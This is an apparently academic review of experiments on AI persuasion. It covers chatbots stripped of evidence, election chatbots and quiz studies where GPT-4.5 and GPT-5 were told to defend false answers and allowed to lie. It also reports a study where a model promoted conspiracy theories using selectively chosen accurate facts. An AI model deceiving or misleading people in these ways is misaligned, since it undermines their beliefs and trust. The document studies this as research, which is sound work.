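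The label "facts and evidence" is a little narrow. The strategies that contribute most to the score are offering alternative explanations, pointing out inconsistencies and fallacies, and presenting conflicting evidence. Among conversations in the same version, first messages with more specific empirical claims scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.19). The score therefore measures reasoned rebuttal more than the number of facts, so the fact-free chatbot is better described as one that gave no reasons. A high score does not mean that the evidence was accurate.

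Participants' explanations suggest that they noticed the difference, which coding the text can't show. After the chat, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive, and asked everyone else why they were not persuaded. In the fact-free version, 5% of participants praised the chatbot's evidence or logic, compared with 35% in the other versions. They also complained more often of insufficient evidence (18% against 7%) and of replies that were off topic or superficial (24% against 4%). Because people were asked what they found persuasive only if their belief had fallen, some of the gap in praise follows from the fact-free version being less persuasive.

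The larger problem is that the fact-free chatbot replaced its evidence with stories and appeals to feeling, so the 7-point gap measures the effect of that substitution rather than of removing facts alone. If analogies about hidden treasure irritated people who had asked a serious question, the stories caused some of the lost persuasion. GPT-4 also sometimes disclosed its restriction. It told one believer in a secret banking elite that it would not use "heavy facts or challenging arguments". Saying this may make a persuader less effective than simply telling a good story.

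Costello and colleagues tried to separate the strategies statistically. With the chatbot version and the other strategy scores held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in facts and evidence was associated with 4.9 points more persuasion. The same increase in stories was associated with 1.1 points less, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that the stories did little harm. But the study did not randomise how much of each strategy a conversation contained, and the model fits the fact-free version badly. Its five paths add up to a predicted loss of 16 points, twice the total loss of about 8 found in the same analysis. The fact-free messages scored so far below the others on evidence that the model's predictions for them were extrapolated from very different conversations.

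An experiment could separate the effects of evidence and stories by varying them independently, so that some people get both, some get only one, and some get a chatbot that only states its disagreement. If evidence adds as much persuasion with stories as without them, the stories are not the explanation.

### The 3.8 points that remained

Belief fell by 3.8 points in Study 1 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3), but without a control group, the study cannot show how much it would have fallen anyway. Some of the drop could reflect how participants were selected, since people chosen for giving high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time. The 3.8 points therefore do not measure how much of the chatbot's influence bypassed reasoning.

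Study 2 did have a control group, in which 203 believers chatted about firefighters, pets or the American medical system. Their belief fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting this from the fall with the fact-free chatbot leaves 2.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 5.2 (calculated here). That is about a quarter of the standard effect, but the estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different participants.

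Any remaining persuasion could have several sources. GPT-4 still told people that the theory was false, and some may have taken its word for it, which can be reasonable. Stories and appeals to empathy may have moved others. GPT-4 also used some reasoning despite the instructions. It asked one participant to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a global group keeping one for centuries. This analogy is an ordinary argument against large conspiracies, and the participant's belief fell from 75 to 50.

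Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, write that when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence, "the effect disappeared". The figures in *Just the Facts* don't support this, because belief still fell about a third as much as in the standard version, and the interval excludes zero. If "effect" means the change compared with an untreated group, the rough subtraction above is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of 5 points. Rani and colleagues may have relied on an earlier version of the results. "Shrank by about two thirds" would be accurate and would support their argument about the importance of evidence just as well.

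### Beliefs that matter to their holders

Participants also rated, from 0 to 8, how important the theory was to their beliefs or understanding of the world. In the seven versions of Study 1 that used evidence, 320 people chose 6 or higher, and their belief fell by 8.0 points on average (5.8 to 10.3). Evidence therefore reduced belief among people who cared about the theory, though apparently by less than among others.

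Compared with a control group, the standard chatbot in Study 2 lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who rated the theory's importance at 6 or higher and by 14.7 points among the rest. The trend across the whole scale was not significant (*p* = 0.11), and the Bayes factor favoured no relation by about 4 to 1. Still, there is probably a moderate relation that Study 2 was too small to detect. The effect shrank by an estimated 2.4 points for each standard deviation of importance, close to the 3.1 points that the same researchers found in a larger 2024 experiment (*p* = 0.001), and Study 1's results point in the same direction.

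The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people respond more to good arguments when an issue matters to them. But in Study 1, the advantage of the evidence-based versions over the fact-free one shrank by 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.2) with each step up the importance scale. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and only 33 people in the fact-free version rated their theory 6 or higher, so the finding needs replication.

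This may not really conflict with the theory, because importance and involvement are not quite the same. A student who may have to sit a proposed exam has a reason to work out whether the exam is a good idea, while someone whose view of the world rests on a belief may think just as hard in order to defend it. Researchers who used the importance of a belief to identify careful readers could therefore find a small quality effect among them and wrongly conclude that they were not weighing the arguments.

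### Fact-free chatbots in two elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) that removing facts also made chatbots that campaigned for politicians less persuasive. The team included Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so this is not independent confirmation, but the topic and the comparison were different. Before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. They measured the effect as the difference in preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots.

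| Gap in preference (95% confidence interval) | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Change when facts were removed | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| Gap left (calculated here) | 4.2 (1.9 to 6.5) | 2.2 (−0.2 to 4.6) |

These designs help with the question Study 1 left open, because any drift in the ratings affects both sides of the gap and cancels out. The 4.2-point gap in Canada therefore reflects persuasion rather than drift, so a chatbot told to avoid facts can still move people somewhat. But the gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so each one's own effect was probably smaller, and the gap is not directly comparable with the 3.8 points for conspiracy beliefs. The interval for Poland includes zero and the one for Canada does not, but the two estimates are too close to show that the countries differed.

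The Polish experiment also tested mild changes to the chatbot. The gap was 1.6 points smaller than with the standard chatbot when messages were not personalised, and 1.8 points smaller when they were less specific, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. With 80% power, the smallest loss these comparisons could detect was about 64% of the effect (calculated here), almost the same limit as in the conspiracy study.

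Polish participants also said how they would vote. None of the differences between versions was significant for the first round, which Lin and colleagues interpret as suggesting "no differences in treatment effects across strategies". The data can't support that conclusion. In their runoff analysis, removing facts reduced the effect on votes for Karol Nawrocki by 7.7 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 14.5. An interval that wide implies 80% power only for a change of at least about 9.6 points (calculated here). If the first-round estimates were about as uncertain, removing facts could have eliminated the first-round effect, which was 9.5 points for one candidate and 6.3 for the other, and the experiment might still have missed it.

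## AI persuaders arguing for true and false answers

Researchers can make a chatbot defend a wrong answer instead of removing its evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had language models argue for correct or incorrect answers to quiz questions. In participants' first conversation, the models persuaded them 82% of the time with true answers and 60% with false ones (*p* = 0.002). In the final conversation, the figures were 81% and 78% (*p* = 0.33). Most of the final conversations were about questions that participants had more or less guessed at, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that they had stopped noticing bad arguments within five short chats. The confidence intervals, power figures and conversions between percentages and log-odds below are approximations calculated from the published results.

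### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants talked to another person instead. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and gave it permission to lie.

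The percentages cover only conversations in which the participant and the model started out disagreeing. They measure how often the participant switched to the model's answer, not how accurate people were or how far their confidence moved. Because there were only two possible answers, comparing the percentages also means comparing participants who started out wrong, when the model argued for the true answer, with participants who started out right, when it argued for the false one.

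The first conversation was about a question the participant had answered confidently. The final conversation was about another confidently answered question in Experiment 4, but in Experiments 1 and 2 it was about a question the participant had answered with the least confidence, because the researchers wanted to make persuasion as easy as possible to observe. Experiment 3 is excluded from the figures for the final conversation because the model always defended a false answer there.

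| Conversations with a language model | Average starting confidence | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Experiments 1 to 4 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Final, Experiments 1, 2 and 4 | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Final, Experiment 1 alone | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Final, Experiment 4 alone | about 90% | 78% | 63% |

About two thirds of the final conversations came from Experiments 1 and 2, where true answers had no advantage. Participants in Experiment 4 had also been through four conversations, but they were confident about the final question. There, true answers did better by 15 points (*p* = 0.06). The change in the pooled figures therefore seems to depend on the question rather than on how long people had been talking to the model.

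### How a ceiling hides a difference

A ceiling effect could in principle produce the same pattern. Percentages have less room to rise as they approach 100, so statisticians often compare them in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds moves 50% to 62%, but 90% only to 94%. Detecting the smaller change with 80% power requires about 860 people per group, compared with about 250 for the larger one.

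Rating scales have the same problem. If 40% of people would choose 100 out of 100 without reading anything, a message that would otherwise raise everyone by 10 points can raise the average by at most 6. The average alone may not reveal this, because an average of 70 can mean that most people are near 70, or that 70% are at 100 and the rest at 0. Researchers therefore need to check the whole distribution and report the share of responses at the maximum.

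A control group can show why ratings are near the top of the scale. Suppose strong and weak messages both produce an average rating of 92. If the control group averages 60, both messages raised ratings a lot, and the scale's upper limit may have hidden a difference between them. If the control group averages 90, ratings were already so high without a message that neither message could raise them much.

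The best way to avoid a ceiling is to choose questions on which people's answers can easily change. Jones and colleagues tested their questions on 90 students beforehand, and the students got 47% right. But the researchers then chose each participant's least certain answer for the final conversation, which pushed the persuasion rate back up. In Experiment 2, where participants never learned the correct answers, the advisor persuaded 89% of them in the final conversation after being wrong four times and 90% after being right four times. The confidence interval for the benefit of a good record extends to about 1.5 in log-odds. A benefit that large would add 8 points to a persuasion rate of 89% but 32 points to a rate of 50%, so there could be a substantial effect despite the null result.

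Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with questions that participants had answered correctly and very confidently. Success fell to 48% for the unreliable advisor and 38% for the reliable one, both near the middle of the scale. The interval now excludes a benefit of more than about 12 points from a good record. Among participants who did learn the correct answers, the benefit was 46 points. The null result for track record therefore persists when success rates are well below the maximum, at least for these questions.

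### Why a ceiling does not explain the missing gap

Between the first and final conversations, the success rate for true answers barely changed, from 82% to 81%, while the rate for false answers rose from 60% to 78%. A ceiling effect could explain why the rate for true answers didn't rise, but not why the rate for false answers did. If true answers had kept their original advantage in log-odds, false answers would have succeeded about 58% of the time in the final conversations.

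A ceiling effect does not seem to explain why only the figure for false answers rose. Unsure people are easier to persuade in general, so both figures might be expected to rise. If the figure for true answers had gained as much in log-odds, it would have reached about 92%. A figure that high is possible, since the always-right advisor in Experiment 1 persuaded 95% of participants in the final conversation.

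The ceiling matters more in the final conversations of Experiment 2, where advisors succeeded about 90% of the time whatever their record. The researchers also measured how far confidence moved towards the model's answer, which left more room for change. Participants who started 23% confident could move by at most about 61 points, and they moved about 45 on average. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, true answers had produced 24 points more movement than false ones. Scaled down to the shorter range, that advantage would be about 16 points. In the final conversations it was −0.1 points in Experiment 2 and −7.7 in Experiment 1, where false answers did slightly better.

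Guessing may be another cause. People who don't know the answer may switch for no particular reason, whichever answer the model defends. Jones and colleagues had no group that answered twice without advice, so they used a formula to estimate how often this would happen, which gave about 40% for the final conversations in Experiment 1. If 40% of people would switch regardless and the rest behaved as in the first conversations, a 22-point gap would shrink to about 13. Guessing could account for some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

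### What the final conversations could detect

The estimated advantage of true answers was 0.94 in log-odds in the first conversations and 0.27 in the final ones. With 387 final conversations, the study had about a 92% chance of detecting an advantage as large as in the first conversations, but only about a 39% chance of detecting one half that size. The interval for the final conversations runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, or from 4 points in favour of false answers to 13 in favour of true ones. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for true answers.

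The two advantages differ by 0.67 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.41, so *p* ≈ 0.10 assuming the two sets of conversations are independent. The contrast between *p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that the advantage changed.

An analysis using each person's starting confidence gives stronger evidence than splitting the conversations into first and final. Across all 677 conversations, the advantage of true answers grew by 0.19 in log-odds for every 10 points of starting confidence (*p* = 0.003). In the fitted model, the advantage was about 1 point for people who started out 50% confident and about 17 points for those who started out 90% confident. This analysis was exploratory, but the confidence-change measure showed the same pattern (*p* = 0.002).

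### People who had little to check the answer against

People really did respond less to the difference between true and false answers when they were unsure. In the fitted model, this was because confidence protected correct beliefs more than incorrect ones. Among people who started out right, the chance of being talked into the wrong answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who started out wrong, the chance of accepting the right answer fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range.

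The researchers suggest that unsure participants knew too little to detect a falsehood. Someone who knows why a floating object displaces its own weight in water can find the error in a bad argument about the canoe, while someone who guessed has to judge the argument by how it sounds. In the elaboration likelihood model, the person who guessed may have the motivation to evaluate the reasons but lack the ability. If so, true and false answers would be equally persuasive because the audience knew too little, not because the AI had bypassed their reasoning.

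This explanation is less certain for two reasons. The study did not randomly assign confidence, so the questions participants felt sure about may have differed in other ways, such as how easily a model could defend the wrong answer. Also, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade overall. Knowing the answer to a particular question may matter more than general expertise, but the study did not measure that knowledge separately.

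There is little sign that repeated exposure alone made people less sensitive. Without feedback, the advantage of true answers did not change detectably over the first four conversations in Experiment 2, and it grew in Experiment 3 (*p* = 0.006). In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over a ten-question quiz. Agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 1.6 points per question when it defended wrong answers, but by a non-significant 0.5 points when it defended right ones.

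### A 43-point gap that mostly existed beforehand

Liu and colleagues included a control group, which the other study lacks. In their main experiment, 180 people took the quiz alone, while others discussed each question with Claude or with a person. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn money by doing well. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong answer.

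Quiz takers chose the answer Claude defended 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. This 43-point gap overstates how much the truth of an answer affected persuasion, because it includes people who already favoured the answer Claude defended. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so without any persuader, quiz takers would have agreed with the right answer about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 30%, a gap of 40 points.

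Compared with that control group, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it defended right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it defended wrong ones. By the definition used in the argument-quality experiments, the advantage of truth is 12.2 − 15.1 = −2.9 points. This small deficit may be due to the scale, since accuracy could rise at most 30 points from the control group's level but could fall by 70. In log-odds, the two effects are almost equal in size, at 0.69 and 0.65. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that Claude was more persuasive when it was right.

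The same problem affects comparisons between AI and human persuaders. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not detectably more persuasive than people when defending right answers (*p* = 0.16), but it was when defending wrong ones (*p* = 0.013). The researchers acknowledge that high baseline accuracy may have left less room for improvement, and recommend using questions that about half of people get right.

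| Advantage over human persuaders | Defending right answers | Defending wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in percentage points | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude, in log-odds | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek, in percentage points | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek, in log-odds | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In percentage points, both models' advantage over people seems to be about three times as large for deception as for honest persuasion. In log-odds, most of that difference disappears, so the data do not establish that the models are especially good at deception. DeepSeek's figures need more caution because the people it is compared with took part in the earlier experiment.

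### Whether truth can stand in for argument quality

Truth does not depend on anyone being persuaded, so using it as the standard avoids O'Keefe's objection to pretests. For language models, the truth of the answer also correlates with one important part of argument quality, the accuracy of the statements used to defend it. Jones and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the conversations, and it found false statements in 94% of those in which a model defended a false answer, but in only 7% of those in which a model defended a true one.

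The link between a true answer and accurate arguments is weaker for human persuaders, who made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer. One correctly argued that a helium balloon moves forwards in an accelerating car, but gave the false reason that helium lets it defy gravity. If an argument like this persuades someone, the result counts in favour of truth even though the person accepted a false reason.

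True conclusions can also be hard to defend. Models were less persuasive when they argued that 0.999…, with the nines continuing forever, equals 1, which is true, than when they argued that it doesn't. In contrast, GPT-4.5 often gave up when it had to defend the wrong answer to a puzzle about when a jar is half full, given that the sourdough starter in it doubles every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, not day 5, which anyone can check by counting back one day. The persuasiveness of a true answer seems to depend partly on how easily people can verify it.

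Accurate statements also don't guarantee a good argument. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a model to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. When it complied, it still had 64% of the effect of a model without that restriction. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have made them harmless, so checking each sentence for accuracy would miss the problem.

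Truth comparisons also break the rule that strong and weak messages should argue for the same side. A model defending a true answer and one defending a false answer argue for opposite conclusions, so one may succeed because its conclusion was more plausible from the start. Experiment 3 allows a partial check, because some participants got no arguments from the AI, only a message saying that one of the answers was correct. The figures below come from the first four questions, for participants who never learned the correct answers.

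| Advice | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Added by conversation | 56 points | 16 points |

The bare statements gave true answers no advantage, so the difference in the conversations probably came from what the model and the participant wrote to each other. This is the study's best evidence that people who feel sure of an answer respond to the quality of the reasons against it. It is not conclusive, because each participant's advisor was either always right or always wrong on these questions, and the advantage in the first conversation was only 6 percentage points (65% against 59%).

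The truth of an answer is a reasonable stand-in for argument quality when people can check the reasoning and researchers confirm that the side defending the true answer argued better. It is a poor stand-in when correct answers are counterintuitive or a persuader can mislead with accurate facts. It can't be used for the many political and moral questions that have no agreed correct answer.

### A fluent model with a weak case

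Experiments that vary argument quality directly have a different problem when a language model writes the arguments. A model told to write a weak argument may still write a decent one, because it organises its points clearly and adds plausible support unasked. Even the fact-free conspiracy chatbot sometimes gave reasons. If the weak arguments are better than intended, they differ less from the strong ones, and the measured effect of argument quality shrinks.

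In the final conversations of Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people when it defended wrong answers, about as many as human persuaders did when they defended right ones (65%). This suggests that a model's weak case can still be persuasive. The gap between true and false answers was 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 points for human persuaders, although the difference between these gaps could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). Human persuaders did worst when they defended a false answer they had rejected. A language model may have less trouble arguing for something it would normally deny.

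Messages with several arguments can also narrow the contrast. Obermaier and Koch (2024) tested what happens when weaker arguments accompany a strong one in *The paradox of argument strength*. In one experiment, a private hospital group recommended an annual health check to young adults. The strong argument was early detection of heart disease and metabolic disorders. The moderate arguments included advice on diet, and the weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a break from daily routine. The table shows average support on a five-point scale.

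| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weaker arguments added | How strong people found the added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate a cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 | Moderate, though meant to be weak |
| Improve a railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | Mostly weak |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | Weak |
| Have a health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | Weak |
| Have a health check | 3.56 | 4.07 | Moderate |

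Adding clearly weak arguments to the strong one made the message less persuasive, while adding moderate ones made it more persuasive. The cultural centre result at first seemed to contradict the railway result, but people had rated the centre's supposedly weak arguments, such as replacing broken terrace tiles, above the middle of the scale. After noticing this, the researchers proposed that it explained the reversal and designed the health check experiment to test the idea. That experiment had only 36 to 45 people per group, and the messages in all four experiments put the weaker arguments first, so the exact size of the effects and the role of order remain uncertain.

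A strong AI message padded with trivial points may persuade less than its best argument would alone, while a weak message containing a few respectable points may persuade more than intended. Both problems shrink the difference in persuasiveness between the two messages. Rating each argument separately may not reveal this, because an argument's effect depends on the others around it.

Obermaier and Koch also tested the weaker arguments without the strong one in their first two experiments. The strong argument did better by 0.39 points for the cultural centre (*d* = 0.45) and by 1.05 points for the railway (*d* = 1.14). The topics differed, so the strength of the weak arguments may not fully explain the difference between these effects. For 80% power, a study would need about 77 people per group with the cultural centre messages and about 12 with the railway messages. Researchers who let a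 model write the weak version should have independent judges rate the finished messages before deciding how many participants to recruit.

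## An AI conversation meant to make people think harder

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that argument quality matters more to people who are affected by the issue, because others may have no reason to examine the arguments, even when the weak ones are plainly weak. If an AI experiment uses an issue with no consequences for its participants, a small quality effect may therefore be due to their lack of involvement rather than to the AI.

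Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 hold conversations meant to make people think harder, and found that conversation added little to persuasion. GPT-4 never argued badly on purpose, so the experiments could not show whether people had become better at telling good arguments from bad. The result is therefore not good evidence against the theory being tested. The quality effects, intervals and sample sizes below are approximations calculated from the published results unless a source is named.

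### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman ran the classic test of the prediction in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted advice on policy, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student then listened to a recording in favour of the final exam. Half read that any changes would take effect the following year, and half read that they would take effect in ten years.

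The recording contained either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The students were told that it had been prepared either by a class at a local high school or by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The same man read every version.

Keeping the number of arguments constant fixed a problem in earlier work, where the number itself could work as a cue. Chaiken (1980) had varied the number of arguments and found that it influenced involved people, while the communicator's likability influenced less involved people.

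The table gives the students' average opinions of the exam in standard deviations, with zero as the overall average.

| | Next year, commission | Next year, school class | In ten years, commission | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| Quality effect | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, the quality effect was about 1.1 when the exam was a year away and 0.3 when it was ten years away. These effects differed significantly (*p* < 0.02), though the interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.15 to 1.4. In contrast, the commission's advantage over the school class was larger for the distant exam (about 0.7) than for the one a year away (about 0.1).

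The quality effect was not significant among students who thought the exam was ten years away, but its interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the arguments. O'Keefe also points out that the model predicts a smaller quality effect when people think little, not an effect of zero.

About two years later, the researchers surveyed another 18 students, who heard no recording and whose opinions averaged −0.18. Compared with that baseline, the commission's weak arguments for the distant exam raised support by 0.43 and its strong arguments by 0.58. Neither change was significant with groups this small. Still, if the estimates are about right, the weak arguments worked three quarters as well as the strong ones, a result that would raise suspicions about a chatbot. Students who expected to face the exam responded very differently to the same two recordings,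 so the small gap between weak and strong arguments must be due to the listeners' situation, not the messages.

The experiment did not measure thinking directly. The researchers gave students four minutes to write down the arguments they remembered, and involvement had no detectable effect on how many they recalled. Students who recalled more arguments also did not agree more with the recording. Petty and colleagues concluded that evaluating arguments matters more than memorising them. That is plausible, but in this experiment they inferred the evaluation from students' opinions. Related experiments that collected people's thoughts provide better evidence. In several of these, involvement widened the gap between how favourably people thought about strong and weak arguments.

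### Three kinds of involvement

*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) bears on how far the 1981 result generalises. Johnson and Eagly combined 38 studies and argued that researchers had used "involvement" for three different things. Outcome-relevant involvement is a stake in the practical consequences, such as having to pass an exam to graduate. Value-relevant involvement comes from a link between the issue and a person's lasting values, as with abortion. Impression-relevant involvement comes from expecting to defend an opinion in front of others.

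The effects in the next table are the persuasion of more involved people minus that of less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means involvement made people harder to persuade.

| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
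| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

As the model predicts, outcome-relevant involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. It had no overall effect on persuasion because these two changes were similar in size. People whose values were at stake resisted both kinds of argument.

As involvement rises, the quality effect grows by 0.57 for outcomes and 0.30 for values (the second-to-last column minus the last), so people defending their values may still notice bad arguments. The figure for values is rough, because it largely compares messages from different studies, which Johnson and Eagly sorted into strong and weak by asking students to rate the arguments. But it shows that total persuasion is a poor guide to how carefully people are reading, because involvement can reduce persuasion and still make people more sensitive to quality.

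### Results that depended on the research group

Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted pattern in studies of outcome-relevant involvement came mostly from Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues. They grouped these studies with one by Leippe and Elkin, because Leippe had also trained at Ohio State, and put everyone else's studies in a second group.

| Research group | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Growth in the quality effect |
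|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Others | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

For the other researchers' studies, the interval for the growth in the quality effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.36. It is probably too narrow, because their results with strong arguments varied more than chance would explain. These studies are compatible with no growth or modest growth, but not with growth close to the Ohio State figure.

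Dividing studies into groups after seeing their results is risky, because one can easily find a division that produces a contrast. But the gap here is large, and moving the Leippe and Elkin study to the other group made little difference. Student ratings provided no evidence that the Ohio State researchers had used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments. Johnson and Eagly suggested that these researchers may have made the issue feel more pressing, or may have been less willing to publish weak results. Johnson and Eagly could not test the first explanation properly because 40% of the studies had no suitable check on involvement.

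The range of topics was also narrow. Sixteen of the 20 studies used college issues, and 11 of those used the exam. Three used advertisements, including the disposable razor ad in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, and only one used a social policy. Studies of AI persuasion, by contrast, tend to use many political issues and few that will affect participants by next year.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that one kind of involvement could explain both the outcome studies and the value studies. They argued that involvement always motivates people to think, but that people who already know a lot or hold a firm opinion use that thinking to defend what they already believe. Johnson and Eagly had acknowledged this possibility but thought it was too early to merge the categories. Johnson and Eagly's data can't settle the question, because the value studies generally used issues that participants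 knew more about. A later dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, described the earlier results as somewhat unstable. It found some support for the idea that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only when people know little about the topic.

Carpenter returned to the prediction in a 2015 meta-analysis of argument quality and type of processing, and the results broadly supported it. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. A team planning an AI study should not count on a quality effect as large as the 1.1 found among the Missouri students. It should also not assume that caring about an issue makes people receptive to good arguments, since the believers in the conspiracy study who cared most about their theories showed otherwise.

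### GPT-4 as a message writer and an interviewer

Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether people become easier to persuade when a message is tailored to them or when they have to engage with it. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position, or in a randomly chosen direction if the participant was neutral. (Because of a programming error, all the neutral participants in the immigration experiment received arguments for more immigration.)

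| Version | Format | Did GPT-4 have the participant's background? | Who supplied the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | One message | No | GPT-4 |
| Tailored | One message | Yes | GPT-4 |
| Direct conversation | Six turns | Yes | GPT-4 |
| Motivational interview | Six turns | Yes | Mostly the participant |

GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. It asked questions and reflected the answers back, with instructions not to introduce new arguments. One control group read about board games and another chatted about them.

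Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after. Compared with the control groups, the AI versions moved their attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except that the motivational interview had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. The researchers had predicted that the interview would do best and the generic message worst.

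Each version had just over 300 people in each experiment. The researchers say this was enough to detect differences of 2 points, and a later analysis put the limit at about 1.5. Those differences are small on the attitude scale but large relative to the effects. An advantage of 1.5 points would be 60% of a 2.5-point effect, or 38% of a 4-point one. Conversation could therefore have made GPT-4 a quarter more persuasive without the experiments reliably detecting it. Argyle and colleagues reply that theories of persuasion normally predict bigger gains. That is a fair point, and the result does count against the idea that a short chat is far more persuasive than a good message.

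### No weak arguments to expose

To test whether extra thinking helps strong arguments and hurts weak ones, researchers need both kinds. Suppose that a conversation makes people think much harder, and that this leaves the strong arguments as persuasive as before but ruins the weak ones. With made-up figures for attitude change in points:

| | One message | Conversation that adds no thinking | Conversation that adds thinking |
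|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak arguments | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality effect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Argyle and colleagues' design covers only the top row, where all three columns are the same. It would not detect that the conversation tripled the quality effect in this example.

The top row still provides some evidence. If GPT-4's arguments were strong and people thought about them more, persuasion should have increased, but there was no detectable increase. However, GPT-4 was arguing against people's existing positions on divisive issues. Thinking more could have led people both to see more merit in its arguments and to come up with more objections, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

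It is also uncertain whether the arguments were equally good in every version. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the core argument of each text in one sentence, converted the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning, and plotted them. Summaries that argued in the same direction overlapped heavily across versions, so the versions made similar points. But a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the evidence, which often determines how good an argument is. The strong and weak messages in the Nijmegen experiment would both be summarised as "the exam will raise grades, improve teaching and lead to better salaries". The plots are therefore much better evidence that the versions had similar content than that their arguments were equally good.

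Argyle and colleagues also write that their results mirror research in which content quality matters more than tailoring or elaboration. The results are compatible with that view but can't support it, because the study didn't vary content quality.

More basically, it is unclear whether the conversations made anyone think harder. The researchers asked participants beforehand how important the issue was to them and checked their attentiveness. Afterwards they asked how confident participants were in their views and how persuasive they had found the message or conversation. None of these questions measures how much people thought about the arguments. Someone who typed six replies may have thought less about them than someone who read a single message and silently argued with it throughout.

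Thought listing would have helped, because people can do it after either a message or a conversation. Researchers could also count how often people questioned a claim or asked for evidence in their typed replies. But people who read a single message typed no replies, so this count could be used only to compare conversations with each other.

Without such a measure, the null result has several possible explanations. The conversations may not have made people think harder, or they may have done so without helping GPT-4's case. The single messages may also have already made people think as much as they were going to. Argyle and colleagues advise caution, noting that elaboration may require more internal motivation than people bring to an experiment like theirs.

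### Paid readers and distant consequences

That caution applies to much AI persuasion research, where participants are often people who take surveys for money. Argyle and colleagues paid theirs $3 and chose a recruitment company partly because its participants are relatively attentive. But attention is not the only factor. The Missouri students sat in cubicles wearing headphones, with little to distract them, and still responded much less to argument quality when the exam was ten years away.

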